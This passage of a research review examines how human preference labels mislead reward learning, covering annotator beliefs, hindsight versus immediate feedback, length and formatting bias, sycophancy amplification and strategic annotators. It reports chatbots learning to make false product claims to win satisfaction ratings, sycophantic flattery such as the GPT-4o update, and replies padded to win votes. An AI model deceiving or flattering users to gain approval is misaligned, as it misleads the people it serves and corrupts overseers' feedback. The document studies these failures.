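They illustrate this with a self-driving car that can take a short road along a cliff or a long one inland. Suppose the cliff road is worth 10 if the car gets through and −90 if it falls, while the inland road is worth 5. The cliff road is better only if the car falls less than 5% of the time. An annotator who has seen a clip of faultless driving and puts the risk of falling at 1% values the cliff road at 9. With β = 1, she prefers it 98% of the time. But if the trained car falls 20% of the time, the cliff road is worth −10 on average.

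With unlimited answers from her, the learner recovers how good each action would be if the car went on to drive as she imagines, rather than as it actually would.

Dandekar and colleagues argue that annotators should ideally hold whichever belief about the agent's abilities leads them to give answers that train the best policy possible from the given clips. If the answers are unlimited and free of noise, and the agent can carry out any policy, annotators should assume it will behave perfectly. If the agent has limits that training won't remove, they should allow for those limits. Holding the ideal belief may require knowledge that no annotator has. It also ties the labels to a particular agent, so answers that suit a clumsy car would make a skilful one needlessly cautious.

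Dandekar and colleagues also bound the harm that a wrong belief can do:

J ≥ J* − δ/(1 − γ).

J* is the average total reward of the policy that training produces from ideal beliefs, and J is the same quantity when the annotator has one wrong belief. The size of her error, δ, is the difference between her Q-value and the ideal one for one action in one situation. If δ = 2, the loss, J* − J, is at most 20 when γ = 0.9 and at most 200 when γ = 0.99. The loss comes close to these limits only if the agent is in the affected situation almost all the time.

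The proof assumes that people compare single actions from a finite set and make no random errors. It also assumes that the learner stores a separate choice for each situation, and that the final policy is consistent with every answer. Neural networks trained on noisy answers violate most of these conditions.

For several wrong beliefs, Dandekar and colleagues put the largest δ into the same formula. That works if each error concerns a different situation, but two errors in the same situation can add up, so the largest one alone doesn't limit the damage. For example, if the best action in a situation is worth 10 and another action is worth 7, an annotator who values them at 8 and 9 is wrong by only 2 on each, but her answers make the agent lose 3 whenever it reaches that situation.

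Dandekar and colleagues tested less idealised training by simulating an agent on a 7-by-7 grid with a goal and two cliff squares. The agent sometimes moved at random, and a simulated annotator judged 100 random journeys using its own assumption about how often the agent did so. The table shows the average score after training.

| Random moves the annotator assumed | Agent made 0% | Agent made 10% | Agent made 30% | Agent made 50% |
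|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

The correct assumption gave the highest score in three of the four columns. The exception was 10% random moves, where assuming perfect control worked better. When the agent made many random moves, an annotator who expected perfect control steered it too close to the cliffs. But at 30% random moves, the correct belief scored only slightly higher than assuming perfect control, and the 95% confidence intervals of the two scores just overlap. With no random moves, assuming 50% worked better than assuming 30%, although 30% was closer to the truth. Accurate beliefs clearly matter in this task, but moving a belief closer to the truth doesn't guarantee a better policy.

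### Does a video of a crash change people's preferences?

Dandekar and colleagues then checked whether real annotators take an agent's abilities into account. They recruited 259 people online to compare videos of a simulated self-driving car. One group first watched the car drive well and overtake safely, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no introductory video. Everyone then judged 15 pairs of clips. Both clips in each pair showed legal driving, but in one the car drove faster and left less room for mistakes.

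Attention checks reduced the sample to 146 people, and the researchers randomly removed eight more to leave 46 in each group. For each person, they averaged only the answers given with extreme confidence.

People who had watched the crash preferred cautious driving more strongly than those who had watched the safe video (p = 0.015, after correction for multiple comparisons). Cliff's delta was 0.31, which means that if one picks a person from each group at random, the crash viewer is 31 percentage points more likely to be the more cautious of the two than the less cautious. Dandekar and colleagues call this a small effect.

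The group that saw no introductory video didn't differ significantly from either the crash group (p = 0.229) or the safe group (p = 0.847). The study therefore shows that two opposite videos can lead people to give different answers, but it provides little evidence about the beliefs that annotators bring to an ordinary labelling job. The comparison also uses only highly confident answers. A video may have changed which answers people felt sure about, in which case the groups' averages come from different selections of questions.

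The crash may also have changed what people cared about. Someone who has just watched a car hit an obstacle may give more weight to safety, regardless of how well she thinks this car drives. Participants' written comments, which GPT-4 scored, suggest that the crash lowered their opinion of the car's driving. That supports the belief explanation but doesn't rule out a change in priorities. Adding a group who watched a human driver crash a different car would help separate the two explanations, because the video would bring danger to mind without giving evidence about the self-driving car.

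### Predicting one's own satisfaction

Some preference queries ask people to compare experiences they have not yet had, such as two holiday plans. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman distinguished decision utility, the weight an outcome has in someone's choice, from experienced utility, how good or bad the outcome feels when it happens. The two can differ even when a person knows all the facts about the options. Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert found that people often expect events to affect them more strongly and for longer than they do, partly because they focus on the event and forget how much else will be going on in their lives, and partly because they underestimate how well they will adapt.

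An annotator might expect a luxury hotel to give her 8 points of satisfaction and a walking holiday 5, when she would actually get 5 from the hotel and 6 from walking. If she answers according to her predictions, the learner will estimate that the hotel is better by 3 points, even with unlimited data, although walking is better by 1.

Whether she has misstated her preference depends on what she wants. If she wants the more enjoyable holiday, she has misstated it. But people also want things they don't expect to enjoy, such as finishing a marathon, and a runner's low rating halfway through wouldn't show that the choice to run was wrong.

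### Judging advice before and after its consequences

A chatbot that gives advice can also influence the prediction people use to judge it. Lang and colleagues leave this out, since the observations in their model depend only on what happened, not on what the system claims. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) study this effect in *RLHS*. They call the value a person expects after talking to the chatbot the foresight value, and the value estimated from likely outcomes the hindsight value. A false promise can raise the foresight value but not the hindsight value, as long as the estimate of the outcome doesn't depend on the promise.

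In their shopping task, a customer needs a particular feature, such as 8K resolution in a television, and can learn the products' features only from the chatbot. Buying a product without the required feature scores −1, buying nothing scores 0, and buying a suitable product scores up to 1, depending on how its price compares with that of the cheapest suitable one.

If no television in the shop has 8K resolution, an honest answer leads to no purchase and a score of 0. Suppose the chatbot says that the cheapest one has it, and the customer is 90% sure that this is true. She expects a score of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8, so with β = 1 she prefers the false answer 69% of the time. From unlimited comparisons like this, the learner estimates that the false answer is better by 0.8 points, when it is worse by 1. If she compared the answers after opening the box, she would prefer the false one only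 27% of the time.

Liang and colleagues trained chatbots using a larger language model to simulate the customer. One version got feedback straight after the conversation, and the other got it after the simulated customer had learned how the purchase turned out. Satisfaction rose during training in both versions, but the customers' true score rose only with hindsight feedback and fell below zero with immediate feedback.

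They then tested the two kinds of chatbot on 200 people in ten shopping scenarios, with ten people per chatbot in each scenario. Participants decided whether to buy, then rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. Buyers then found out whether the product met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers could return the product.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight |
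|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally before they knew the outcome, although one was leading them to much worse purchases. Immediate ratings were significantly related to the true score for the chatbot trained on hindsight, but not for the one trained on immediate ratings. The reliability of an annotator's first impression therefore depends on how the system behaves, and training can reduce it.

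Liang and colleagues report very small p-values for these differences (4 × 10⁻⁸ for the true score). They seem to have treated participants as independent in these tests, although groups of ten saw the same scenario and chose from replies written in advance, so the results are probably less certain than the p-values suggest. The gap is still large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation. But the researchers, not the participants, chose the requirements, and the outcome was a fact about a product, so the study shows how false claims distort a forecast and doesn't test whether people mispredict their own feelings. The training feedback also didn't come from people, so the study doesn't establish how strongly training on real customers' ratings would change a chatbot's behavior in the same direction.

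Judging advice in hindsight can also mislead, because bad advice sometimes turns out well. Suppose a chatbot recommends a used laptop. The laptop works well 80% of the time, which is worth 2 points, and otherwise fails and destroys the owner's files, which is worth −20. The recommendation is worth −2.4 points on average, so buying nothing, which is worth 0, is better. Yet if each annotator sees one outcome and answers with β = 1, the recommendation beats buying nothing in about 70% of comparisons, because most buyers were lucky. Even with unlimited answers, a learner that scores only the advice will estimate that it is about 0.9 points better than buying nothing. The learner can avoid this error by learning the value of each outcome separately, then averaging those values weighted by how often each outcome occurs.

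## Which cues and shortcuts push answers in one direction?

An annotator may have all the information she needs and still not use it. Checking a reply can take minutes, but she can see at a glance whether it is long, confident or neatly laid out. If she relies on that first impression, her mistakes will favour replies that look good.

### Satisficing

In 1991, the survey researcher Jon Krosnick described how some people settle for an answer that seems good enough when a question would take real effort to answer well, which he called satisficing. They may think less carefully about the question (weak satisficing) or skip the thinking and pick something that looks reasonable (strong satisficing). They may choose the first acceptable option, agree with whatever the question asserts or rate every item the same. People satisfice more when questions are hard and when a long questionnaire has tired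 them.

The effect on reward learning depends on what a tired annotator does instead of comparing the replies. If she picks at random, the learned reward gap is too small but the order is right, as with the hurried annotator earlier. A shortcut can reverse the order. Suppose the short necklace reply is again worth 5 points to her and the long one 4. With β = 1, she picks the short one 73% of the time when she compares them properly. If she is too tired to compare them on 40% of queries and always picks the longer reply on those, she picks the short one only 44% of the time overall, and the learned reward ranks the long reply higher.

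Attention checks don't solve this problem, because they mainly catch people who aren't reading at all. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) planted replies that belonged to a different prompt, and annotators rated them lower more than 97% of the time. Confident wording still influenced those annotators. In *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), ten AI agents each trained a chatbot, and website visitors voted between pairs of answers. In the first round, voters passed 100 of 102 attention checks. The longer answer still won most of the votes.

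### Inspecting doubtful labels

Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, looked for bad labels in Anthropic-HH, a public dataset of comparisons between chatbot replies. They scored each pair with eight highly ranked reward models and counted how many agreed with the human label. All eight models disagreed with 7.1% of the labels, and only one to three agreed with another 18.7%.

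These figures, about 26% in total, aren't an error rate, because the reward models can be wrong. Yeh and colleagues found that they often disagreed with one another. They may also share the annotators' biases. If the reward models also favour long replies, they will agree with a label that an annotator chose because of length.

Yeh and colleagues therefore had three people judge 160 pairs, 40 from each of four levels of agreement, and explain their answers. The three could also say that both replies were good or both were bad. The researchers then looked at pairs where all eight reward models and most of the three people rejected the original label, and classified 64% of these cases as plain mislabelling. The published percentages would fit 21 cases out of 33, so the sample is small. In one example, a user who liked the idea of board games for a date asked for other activities. The original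 annotator chose a reply that suggested board games again over one that suggested dancing, hiking and cooking.

Many other doubtful labels came from pairs in which both replies were bad. The original annotators had to choose one anyway, and Yeh and colleagues suggest that they chose arbitrarily or relied on unimportant details. Cues such as length or tone can therefore easily influence these choices.

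### Length

In the first round of RSI Arena, the longer answer won 72% of the votes that named a winner. This doesn't mean that length alone wins 72% of votes. Better chatbots may write longer answers, and long answers often contain more lists and headings. Huang and colleagues allow for this by adding style to the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(quality gap + γ·style gap))).

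The quality gap is the difference between the two chatbots' ratings, and γ measures how strongly a difference in style goes with winning. With adjustments for chatbot and formatting, an answer one standard deviation longer had 1.18 times the odds of winning in the first round and 1.48 times in the second. In an otherwise even contest, the longer answer would have a 54% chance of winning in the first round and a 60% chance in the second. The first-round estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect.

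Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, found a smaller effect of length in 127,092 votes on Compar:IA, a French government website where people vote between anonymous chatbots. After they adjusted for chatbot, formatting and language, greater length was associated with 8.3% higher odds of winning, which equals a 52% chance in an otherwise even contest.

The preference for length also varies between languages. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a benchmark for language models that judge replies, found that people favoured longer replies most often in Hindi, where the longer reply won 85.6% of comparisons for relevance. Machine judges also favour longer replies. When people called a pair a tie and the machine judge didn't, it chose the longer reply 68.7% of the time.

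### Formatting

Zilinskas and colleagues also measured formatting. The table shows how much higher the odds of winning were for a reply with one standard deviation more of each feature. All figures allow for differences between chatbots, and the last column uses slightly fewer votes than the others.

| Feature | On its own | With other formatting in the model | With length and language in the model too |
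|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |

Most of the estimates shrink because these features tend to appear together. A reply with headers often has lists and bold text too, so a model that includes only headers attributes the effect of all three to headers. Which feature appears to matter also changes between studies. In the first round of RSI Arena, lists had the strongest association with winning, and in the second round bold text had almost none. The evidence that people favour formatted replies is therefore much stronger than the evidence about which kind of formatting they favour.

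Adjusting for style substantially changes public rankings. When Zilinskas and colleagues adjusted for formatting, length and language together, 36 of 116 chatbots moved by at least ten places. Arena.ai, another public ranking based on votes, has shown style-adjusted results by default since May 2025.

### Confident tone

Hosking and colleagues tested how tone affects ratings by giving chatbots hidden instructions. Some told the chatbot to answer cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, and others to answer authoritatively and persuasively. One group of annotators rated the overall quality of the replies, a second marked errors, and a third rated how assertive and complex the replies were. The instructions could also have changed how many errors the replies contained, so the researchers checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves.

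In a study by Hosking and colleagues, a reply's confidence was a misleading cue for annotators who wanted accuracy. Annotators missed factual errors in general, and missed more of them in assertive replies. They also marked more errors in cautious replies than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer. The cautious replies tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong.

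Perceived assertiveness also correlated with overall quality ratings, at 0.68. This is weaker evidence of bias, because a confident tone may be justified in a good reply. In a separate part of the study, refusing to answer lowered quality ratings far more than factual errors did. That fits satisficing, since raters can spot a refusal immediately but have to work to find a false claim.

First impressions also affected the error ratings. When a reply answered a different prompt, annotators rightly called it irrelevant. They also marked more factual errors in it, despite instructions to judge factual accuracy regardless of the request. Asking about each quality separately therefore doesn't guarantee independent judgements.

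### Position on the screen

Large chatbot datasets show little sign that people favour whichever reply comes first, as a satisficer who takes the first acceptable option would. On Compar:IA, the chatbot labelled A won 49.94% of the votes that named a winner, although Zilinskas and colleagues note that this fits the balanced way the dataset was put together. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) found that people chose the second reply almost exactly half the time when the order was random. Three machine judges favoured the second reply, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, which chose it more than 60% of the time. The machine judges in *PRIMEAPE* favoured the first.

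Position could affect individuals even when the overall split is even, because people who favour the left could cancel out people who favour the right. Random placement limits the error this causes. If an annotator prefers the short necklace reply by one point and adds one point to whichever reply is on the left, she chooses the short reply 88% of the time when it is on the left and 50% when it is on the right. Overall she chooses it 69% of the time, so the learner underestimates the gap, but the position bias doesn't favour either kind of reply. If the short reply always appeared on the left, the learner would infer a gap of 2 instead of 1.

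### Agreement with the reader

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter users when it shouldn't. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested whether human labels encourage it. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of replies from the helpfulness part of Anthropic-HH on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful or better matched the user's beliefs, then used these features to predict which reply people chose. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, and truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be chosen. No single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

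In a second experiment, crowdworkers chose between a reply that endorsed a user's misconception and one that corrected it. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise as false. The test was demanding because the researchers had selected the most persuasive of 4,096 drafts for each sycophantic reply. The crowdworkers couldn't look anything up and weren't the users who held the misconception, so some of their mistakes may reflect missing knowledge more than a liking for agreement.

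A reply that agrees with a true claim is not sycophantic, so *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to judge whether the user's claim was valid and how far each reply endorsed it. The table shows, in percentage points, how often the chosen reply was the more agreeable one minus how often it was the less agreeable one. HH-RLHF is another name for Anthropic-HH.

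| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

When one reply was more agreeable than the other, it won about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. Much of this preference appears where agreement was reasonable. But users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on answers to their own messages, also strongly preferred replies that agreed with invalid moral claims. That preference was weak in HH-RLHF and slightly reversed in Community Alignment, which asks people in five countries to compare replies. These results weaken the claim that people generally reward flattery, but don't rule out a strong bias in particular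 settings. The datasets also differ in their replies and instructions, so the gaps can't be attributed to the type of annotator alone.

### Is a cue a mistake or a reason?

A longer reply may explain more, and bold text can help a reader find the answer. An annotator who picks a reply for these reasons has reported her preference correctly. Critics can therefore argue that adjusting a ranking for style removes real differences in quality along with the bias.

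Suppose each extra 100 words adds detail worth 0.4 points to an annotator, but also makes the reply seem 0.2 points better than it is. A reward model fitted to her answers will therefore add 0.6 points per 100 words. Without a correction for length, the learned reward keeps the 0.2 error, but adjusting for length removes the whole 0.6, including the 0.4 that she cares about. We can't tell from her answers alone how much of the 0.6 is error.

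An experiment can split it by changing a reply's length without changing its content. Researchers could pad a reply, check that its useful information hasn't changed, and see whether annotators rate it higher. In this example, that would measure the 0.2 directly. They could also ask the same person again, giving her enough time and a verified list of the facts in each reply. If she still prefers the longer one, her first answer was probably not a shortcut. Hosking and colleagues came close to the first design, but their instructions changed the content along with the tone, so they had to check the errors themselves.

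So far, the evidence from rankings supports both sides. Zilinskas and colleagues compared their adjusted rankings with outside benchmarks and found no sign that adjustment made the rankings better measures of ability. In RSI Arena, the agents received the votes on their chatbots and then trained the chatbots for three more days. One chatbot's median answer grew from 61 to 508 tokens, and the chatbot gained 172 points relative to NVIDIA's own version of the same model, even after adjustment for style. Some of its original answers were probably too short to be useful. But the adjustment can't separate useful detail from padding, so this result doesn't show how much of the extra text helped.

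When researchers study agreement, they can check whether the user's claim is true. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that when a dataset is full of valid claims, rewarding agreement may be justified and still teach a chatbot that agreement itself is good.

### How a small bias becomes a large one

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when a preference for agreement causes training to make a chatbot more sycophantic. They consider a prompt in which the user believes something false. Each possible reply either agrees with the user or corrects them, and before training the chatbot agrees with probability p.

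Training then seeks a high learned reward but penalises the policy for moving away from its starting point. The best policy under this rule multiplies the original chance of each reply by e^(k·r̂) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Here r̂ is the learned reward of the reply, and k is larger when the penalty is weaker. Let m₁ be the average of e^(k·r̂) over the agreeing replies, weighted by how often the original chatbot gives them, and m₀ the same average over the correcting replies. The chance of agreement after training is

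p·m₁/(p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀).

This is higher than p exactly when m₁ is greater than m₀. If k is small, this means that agreement increases when agreeing replies have a higher average learned reward than correcting ones.

Shapira and colleagues trace this difference in reward back to the labels. Only comparisons between an agreeing reply and a correcting one can reveal it. For each such pair, let P be the chance that annotators prefer the agreeing reply. The bias is the average log-odds:

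B = average of log(P/(1 − P)).

If people answer according to the Bradley-Terry model and the learner has unlimited data, the difference between the two average rewards equals B. So when B is positive, weak training increases sycophancy.

For example, suppose annotators prefer the agreeing reply 60% of the time in every mixed pair, so B is log 1.5, or about 0.41. If the chatbot agrees 30% of the time before training, it agrees 39% of the time after training with k = 1, 76% with k = 5 and 96% with k = 10. Training can turn a modest bias in the labels into almost constant agreement because each increase of 1 in k multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5.

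However, training can favour correction even when agreeing replies win most comparisons. Suppose nine in ten correcting replies lose to the agreeing replies 60% of the time, but the tenth wins 99% of the time. Agreeing replies then win 54% of all comparisons, but B is about −0.1, so training favours correction.

The average reward can also be misleading when training is strong. Suppose every correcting reply has a reward of 0, while 5% of agreeing replies have a reward of 3 and the rest have −0.2. The agreeing replies are slightly worse on average, so weak training reduces agreement. But with k = 1, the few agreeing replies with very high rewards raise m₁ to 1.78, while m₀ is 1, so a chatbot that agreed 30% of the time before training agrees 43% of the time afterward.

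Real answers may not fit the Bradley-Terry model, but Shapira and colleagues show that a positive B still leads to a higher average reward for agreement if B is large enough compared with the model's error. If all the real and predicted chances for mixed pairs lie between 10% and 90%, and the predictions are off by 2 percentage points on average, B must be above about 0.22.

To see how often the condition holds, they wrote prompts in which a user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the chatbot's answer. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each prompt and scored them with public reward models. Agreeing replies had the higher average reward for roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. They then had a chatbot write several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more replies increased sycophancy on the prompts where agreeing replies had the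 higher average reward and reduced it on the others.

This is good evidence that the learned reward predicts the direction of the change, but weaker evidence about human error, because the researchers scored replies with finished reward models and didn't measure B in the labels used to train them. Their theory also assumes unlimited data and perfect optimisation. When Sharma and colleagues earlier optimised against the reward model used to train Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy rose and others fell. That fits a theory in which the direction depends on the prompt and on how strong the training is.

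### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI wrote that such feedback can favour agreeable replies and had probably amplified the problem. Its early assessment was that several changes, including this reward, changes to memory and the use of fresher data, may have contributed together. It believed that the combination had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy under control. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too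 much on short-term feedback.

Shapira and colleagues' condition shows how a change of weights could have this effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that correcting replies score 0.5 points higher on the main signal and agreeing replies score 0.4 points higher on user ratings. If the main signal has 90% of the weight, correction leads by 0.41 points overall. If it has only 40%, agreement leads by 0.04, although neither signal has changed. OpenAI published no figures showing how much the ratings contributed. A thumbs-up is also a rating of a single reply, not an answer to a preference question. It isn't necessarily a mistake either, since a user may enjoy a flattering reply and only later regret acting on it.

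OpenAI also relied on user feedback when it decided to release the update. It tested the update on a small number of users and looked at their ratings, side-by-side preferences and use of the chatbot. The results were good, although some expert testers had said the chatbot's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, and the company went ahead because the users who had tried the update seemed to like it.

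## When do people answer to steer the system?

An annotator who is swayed by length or tone is still trying to say which reply is better. But if she knows that a system will learn from her answer, she may choose that answer for its effect on the system.

People may do this with good intentions. Suppose again that the short necklace reply is worth 5 points to an annotator and the long one 4, so that with β = 1 she picks the short one 73% of the time. To make sure that the chatbot learns to be brief, she picks the short one 95% of the time instead. This helps a learner that has few answers and only needs to rank the replies correctly. If she picks the short one 73% of the time, the majority of five answers is right 87% of the time. If she picks it 95% of the time, the majority is right 99.9% of the time.

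But the learner now infers a gap of 2.9 points instead of 1. Suppose it later compares a long, correct reply with a short one containing a mistake that lowers its value to her by 2 points. Even if the learner deducts the right amount for the mistake, it will rate the short reply 0.9 points higher, although that reply is 1 point worse for her.

Exaggerating can still help her, because training usually penalises a policy for moving away from its starting point. If the chatbot starts out giving the two replies equally often, and k = 1 in the formula that Shapira and colleagues use, a learned gap of 1 raises the share of short replies to 73%, while a gap of 3 raises it to 95%, so an annotator who finds the chatbot slow to change has a reason to overstate her preference.

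### Should a learner assume that people are teaching?

A learner could try to account for teaching, but it may misjudge who is teaching. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) study this problem for demonstrations, where a learner infers an objective by watching someone act. A literal person does what is best for the task, while a pedagogic person, or teacher, does what best reveals the objective. Milli and Dragan ask whether mistaking a literal person for a teacher does more harm than the reverse.

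In their example, a robot knows that it may walk on pavement but not whether it may walk on grass. If grass is allowed, a literal person is equally likely to take either route, while a teacher always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. If grass is forbidden, both take the pavement. Suppose the robot starts with an even chance that grass is allowed, then sees someone take the pavement. The chance falls to one third if the robot assumes the person is literal, and to zero if it assumes the person is a teacher, because a teacher would have taken the grass if it were allowed.

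If a robot assumes a person is answering literally when they are trying to teach it, the robot will be too unsure, but more examples can correct this. If it instead mistakes literal answers for teaching, it may become certain of something false and then have no reason to ask or check again.

Milli and Dragan prove that this ordering holds whenever the person and the learner share the same payoff U, such as the accuracy of what the learner infers:

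U(teaching, literal) ≥ U(literal, literal) ≥ U(literal, teaching).

The first word in each bracket describes how the person behaves, and the second what the learner assumes. The first inequality holds because a teacher adapts her behaviour to a learner that assumes literal behaviour, so she does at least as well as a literal person would. The second holds because a learner does best with a literal person when it correctly assumes she is literal. Wrongly assuming literal behaviour is therefore never worse than wrongly assuming teaching.

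The first step fails if an annotator's attempt to teach misleads the learner. The annotator who picks the short reply 95% of the time helps a learner that only needs to know which reply is preferred, but misleads one that also needs to know by how much. The theorem doesn't cover annotators whose objectives differ from the system's, because they don't share a payoff with it.

Milli and Dragan then used data from 60 people in an earlier experiment. Participants crossed a grid to a goal worth 10 points. Each of three tile colours was either safe or lost the player 2 points, which gives eight possible reward functions. One group earned points only for their own moves. The other group also earned the points scored by a second person, who would watch their moves and then play on a different grid. People in this teaching group more often visited several safe colours and walked over safe tiles repeatedly.

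The worst combination was a literal person and a learner that assumed teaching, as the theorem predicts. But even with the teaching group, the learner that assumed literal behaviour did slightly better than the one that assumed teaching, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. One reason is that not everyone who has a reason to teach does so. The teaching model described only 70% of that group better than the literal model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated such a mixture, the accuracy of the learner that assumed teaching fell to 90%, while the other learner's hardly changed. That fall is too small to explain the whole result, so people must have departed from the teaching model in other ways too.

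Giving the learner a more accurate model of people's behaviour didn't help. Milli and Dragan show why with an example of nine observations. People with objective 1 did X twice and Y once, and people with objective 2 did Y twice and Z four times. One model matches these frequencies exactly, so it gives Y a probability of one third under either objective. Observing Y therefore doesn't help the learner infer which objective a person has. A second model wrongly gives Y a probability of two thirds under objective 2. It predicts behaviour less well, but under this model Y is evidence for objective 2, which is the correct objective in two of the three observations of Y.

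The example depends on a second error, because the learner starts by treating the objectives as equally likely when objective 2 accounts for six of the nine observations. With the right starting belief, the accurate model would also favour objective 2. So a better response model can make a learner worse if another part of the learner is wrong, which is a good reason to be cautious about elaborate assumptions. But the grid experiment concerns demonstrations and doesn't show how often annotators teach through preference queries.

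### Turning down money to train an AI

The ultimatum game provides better evidence that people change their choices to influence a learner. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other rejects the proposal, neither gets anything. In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023), participants responded to 24 proposals for splitting $10, half supposedly from an AI and half from another person. The participant's share ranged from $1 to $6, and the researchers counted $3 or less as unfair. Participants received 5% of their earnings from one random round as a bonus, so rejecting an unfair offer cost them at most 15 cents.

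The researchers told some participants that their choices would train an AI. In the first experiment, these participants expected to face the AI themselves in a later session with higher bonuses. The second experiment added a group who knew that only other people would face it. The table compares each group's acceptance of unfair offers with that of a control group who heard nothing about training. The last column is calculated from the reported test statistics and group sizes.

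| Experiment | Who would face the AI | People trained / control | p-value | Drop in acceptance, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | The participant | 110 / 103 | 0.01 | about 0.4 |
| Second | The participant | 127 / 101 | below 0.001 | about 0.6 |
| Second | Other people | 107 / 101 | below 0.001 | about 0.7 |

In the second experiment, the two training groups didn't differ significantly, so people hoping to get better offers themselves can't be the whole explanation. But only the training groups saw a webcam icon and a reminder that the AI would use the round for training. Some people in those groups may have rejected unfair offers because they felt watched, whether or not they wanted to teach the AI anything.

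*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments with the same pattern. Each had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, a news article from Washington University in St. Louis (WashU). Participants who had trained an AI kept rejecting more unfair offers when they later played again, even though they knew their choices would not train one. Steering can therefore leave a habit that outlasts its purpose. The researchers didn't ask about motives, and Kool told WashU that participants may have followed a natural tendency to reject unfair offers, without thinking about future consequences.

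A later study separates the wish for fairness from the wish for money. In Treiman, Ho and Kool's *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (2025), which covers three experiments, the AI would respond to proposals in a follow-up session instead of making them. Someone who wanted the most money should therefore accept low offers, so that the AI would learn to accept them later. Participants rejected unfair offers anyway, and the researchers conclude that they relied more on intuition than on deliberation. The result is evidence that participants weren't calculating personal gain, but someone who had thought it over and was willing to give up money for a fair AI would also have rejected the offers.

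Whether such choices mislead a learner depends on what the system does with them. Suppose accepting $2 is worth 1 point more to someone than rejecting it, so with β = 1 she accepts 73% of the time. If she also thinks rejecting it will make an AI fairer, and values that at 2 points, she accepts only 27% of the time. A learner that ignores this second reason infers that she would rather have nothing than $2. If the AI makes offers to her, this error may help her, because the AI will offer more, but if it negotiates for her, it will turn down money she wants.

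These experiments involve real payments, whereas an annotator who answers a preference query usually gives up nothing by picking the worse reply. She therefore has less to lose by steering, and she has no stake in the two replies that would give her a reason to answer honestly.

### Averages, medians and exaggeration

When a system has to compromise between several people, each of them may gain by misreporting their preferences. The resulting labels look like strong preferences, and a learner has no direct way to detect the exaggeration. A single annotator has no reason to misreport if data is unlimited and there is no penalty for moving away from the starting point, because honest answers already produce the policy that is best for her.

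Suppose three people choose how detailed a chatbot's replies should be, on a scale where 0 is terse and 1 is exhaustive. Their ideal values are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and each wants the result to be as close as possible to their own ideal. If all three report honestly and the system averages their reports, the result is 0.5. The third person can instead report 1.7, which moves the average to their ideal, (0.2 + 0.5 + 1.7)/3 = 0.8.

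The median of the honest reports is also 0.5, but the third person can't raise it. A report of 0.8, 1.7 or 100 leaves 0.5 in the middle, and a report below 0.5 would move the result further from 0.8. Similarly, the first person can't lower the median, and the second already has the ideal result. None of the three can do better by misreporting, whatever the others report.

Limiting the scale to values from 0 to 1 reduces exaggeration but doesn't prevent it, since the third person could still move the average to 0.57 by reporting 1. Using the median removes the incentive to exaggerate, but it ignores how far away the outer values are. With ideals of 0.2, 0.3 and 1, the average is 0.5 and the median is 0.3. The median would still be 0.3 if the third person's ideal were 0.4.

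Annotators answering preference queries choose between replies instead of reporting a number like 1.7. But an annotator who always picks the more detailed reply, even when both are too long for her, gives the same answers as someone who wants more detail than any of the replies contain.

### What a single strategic annotator can do

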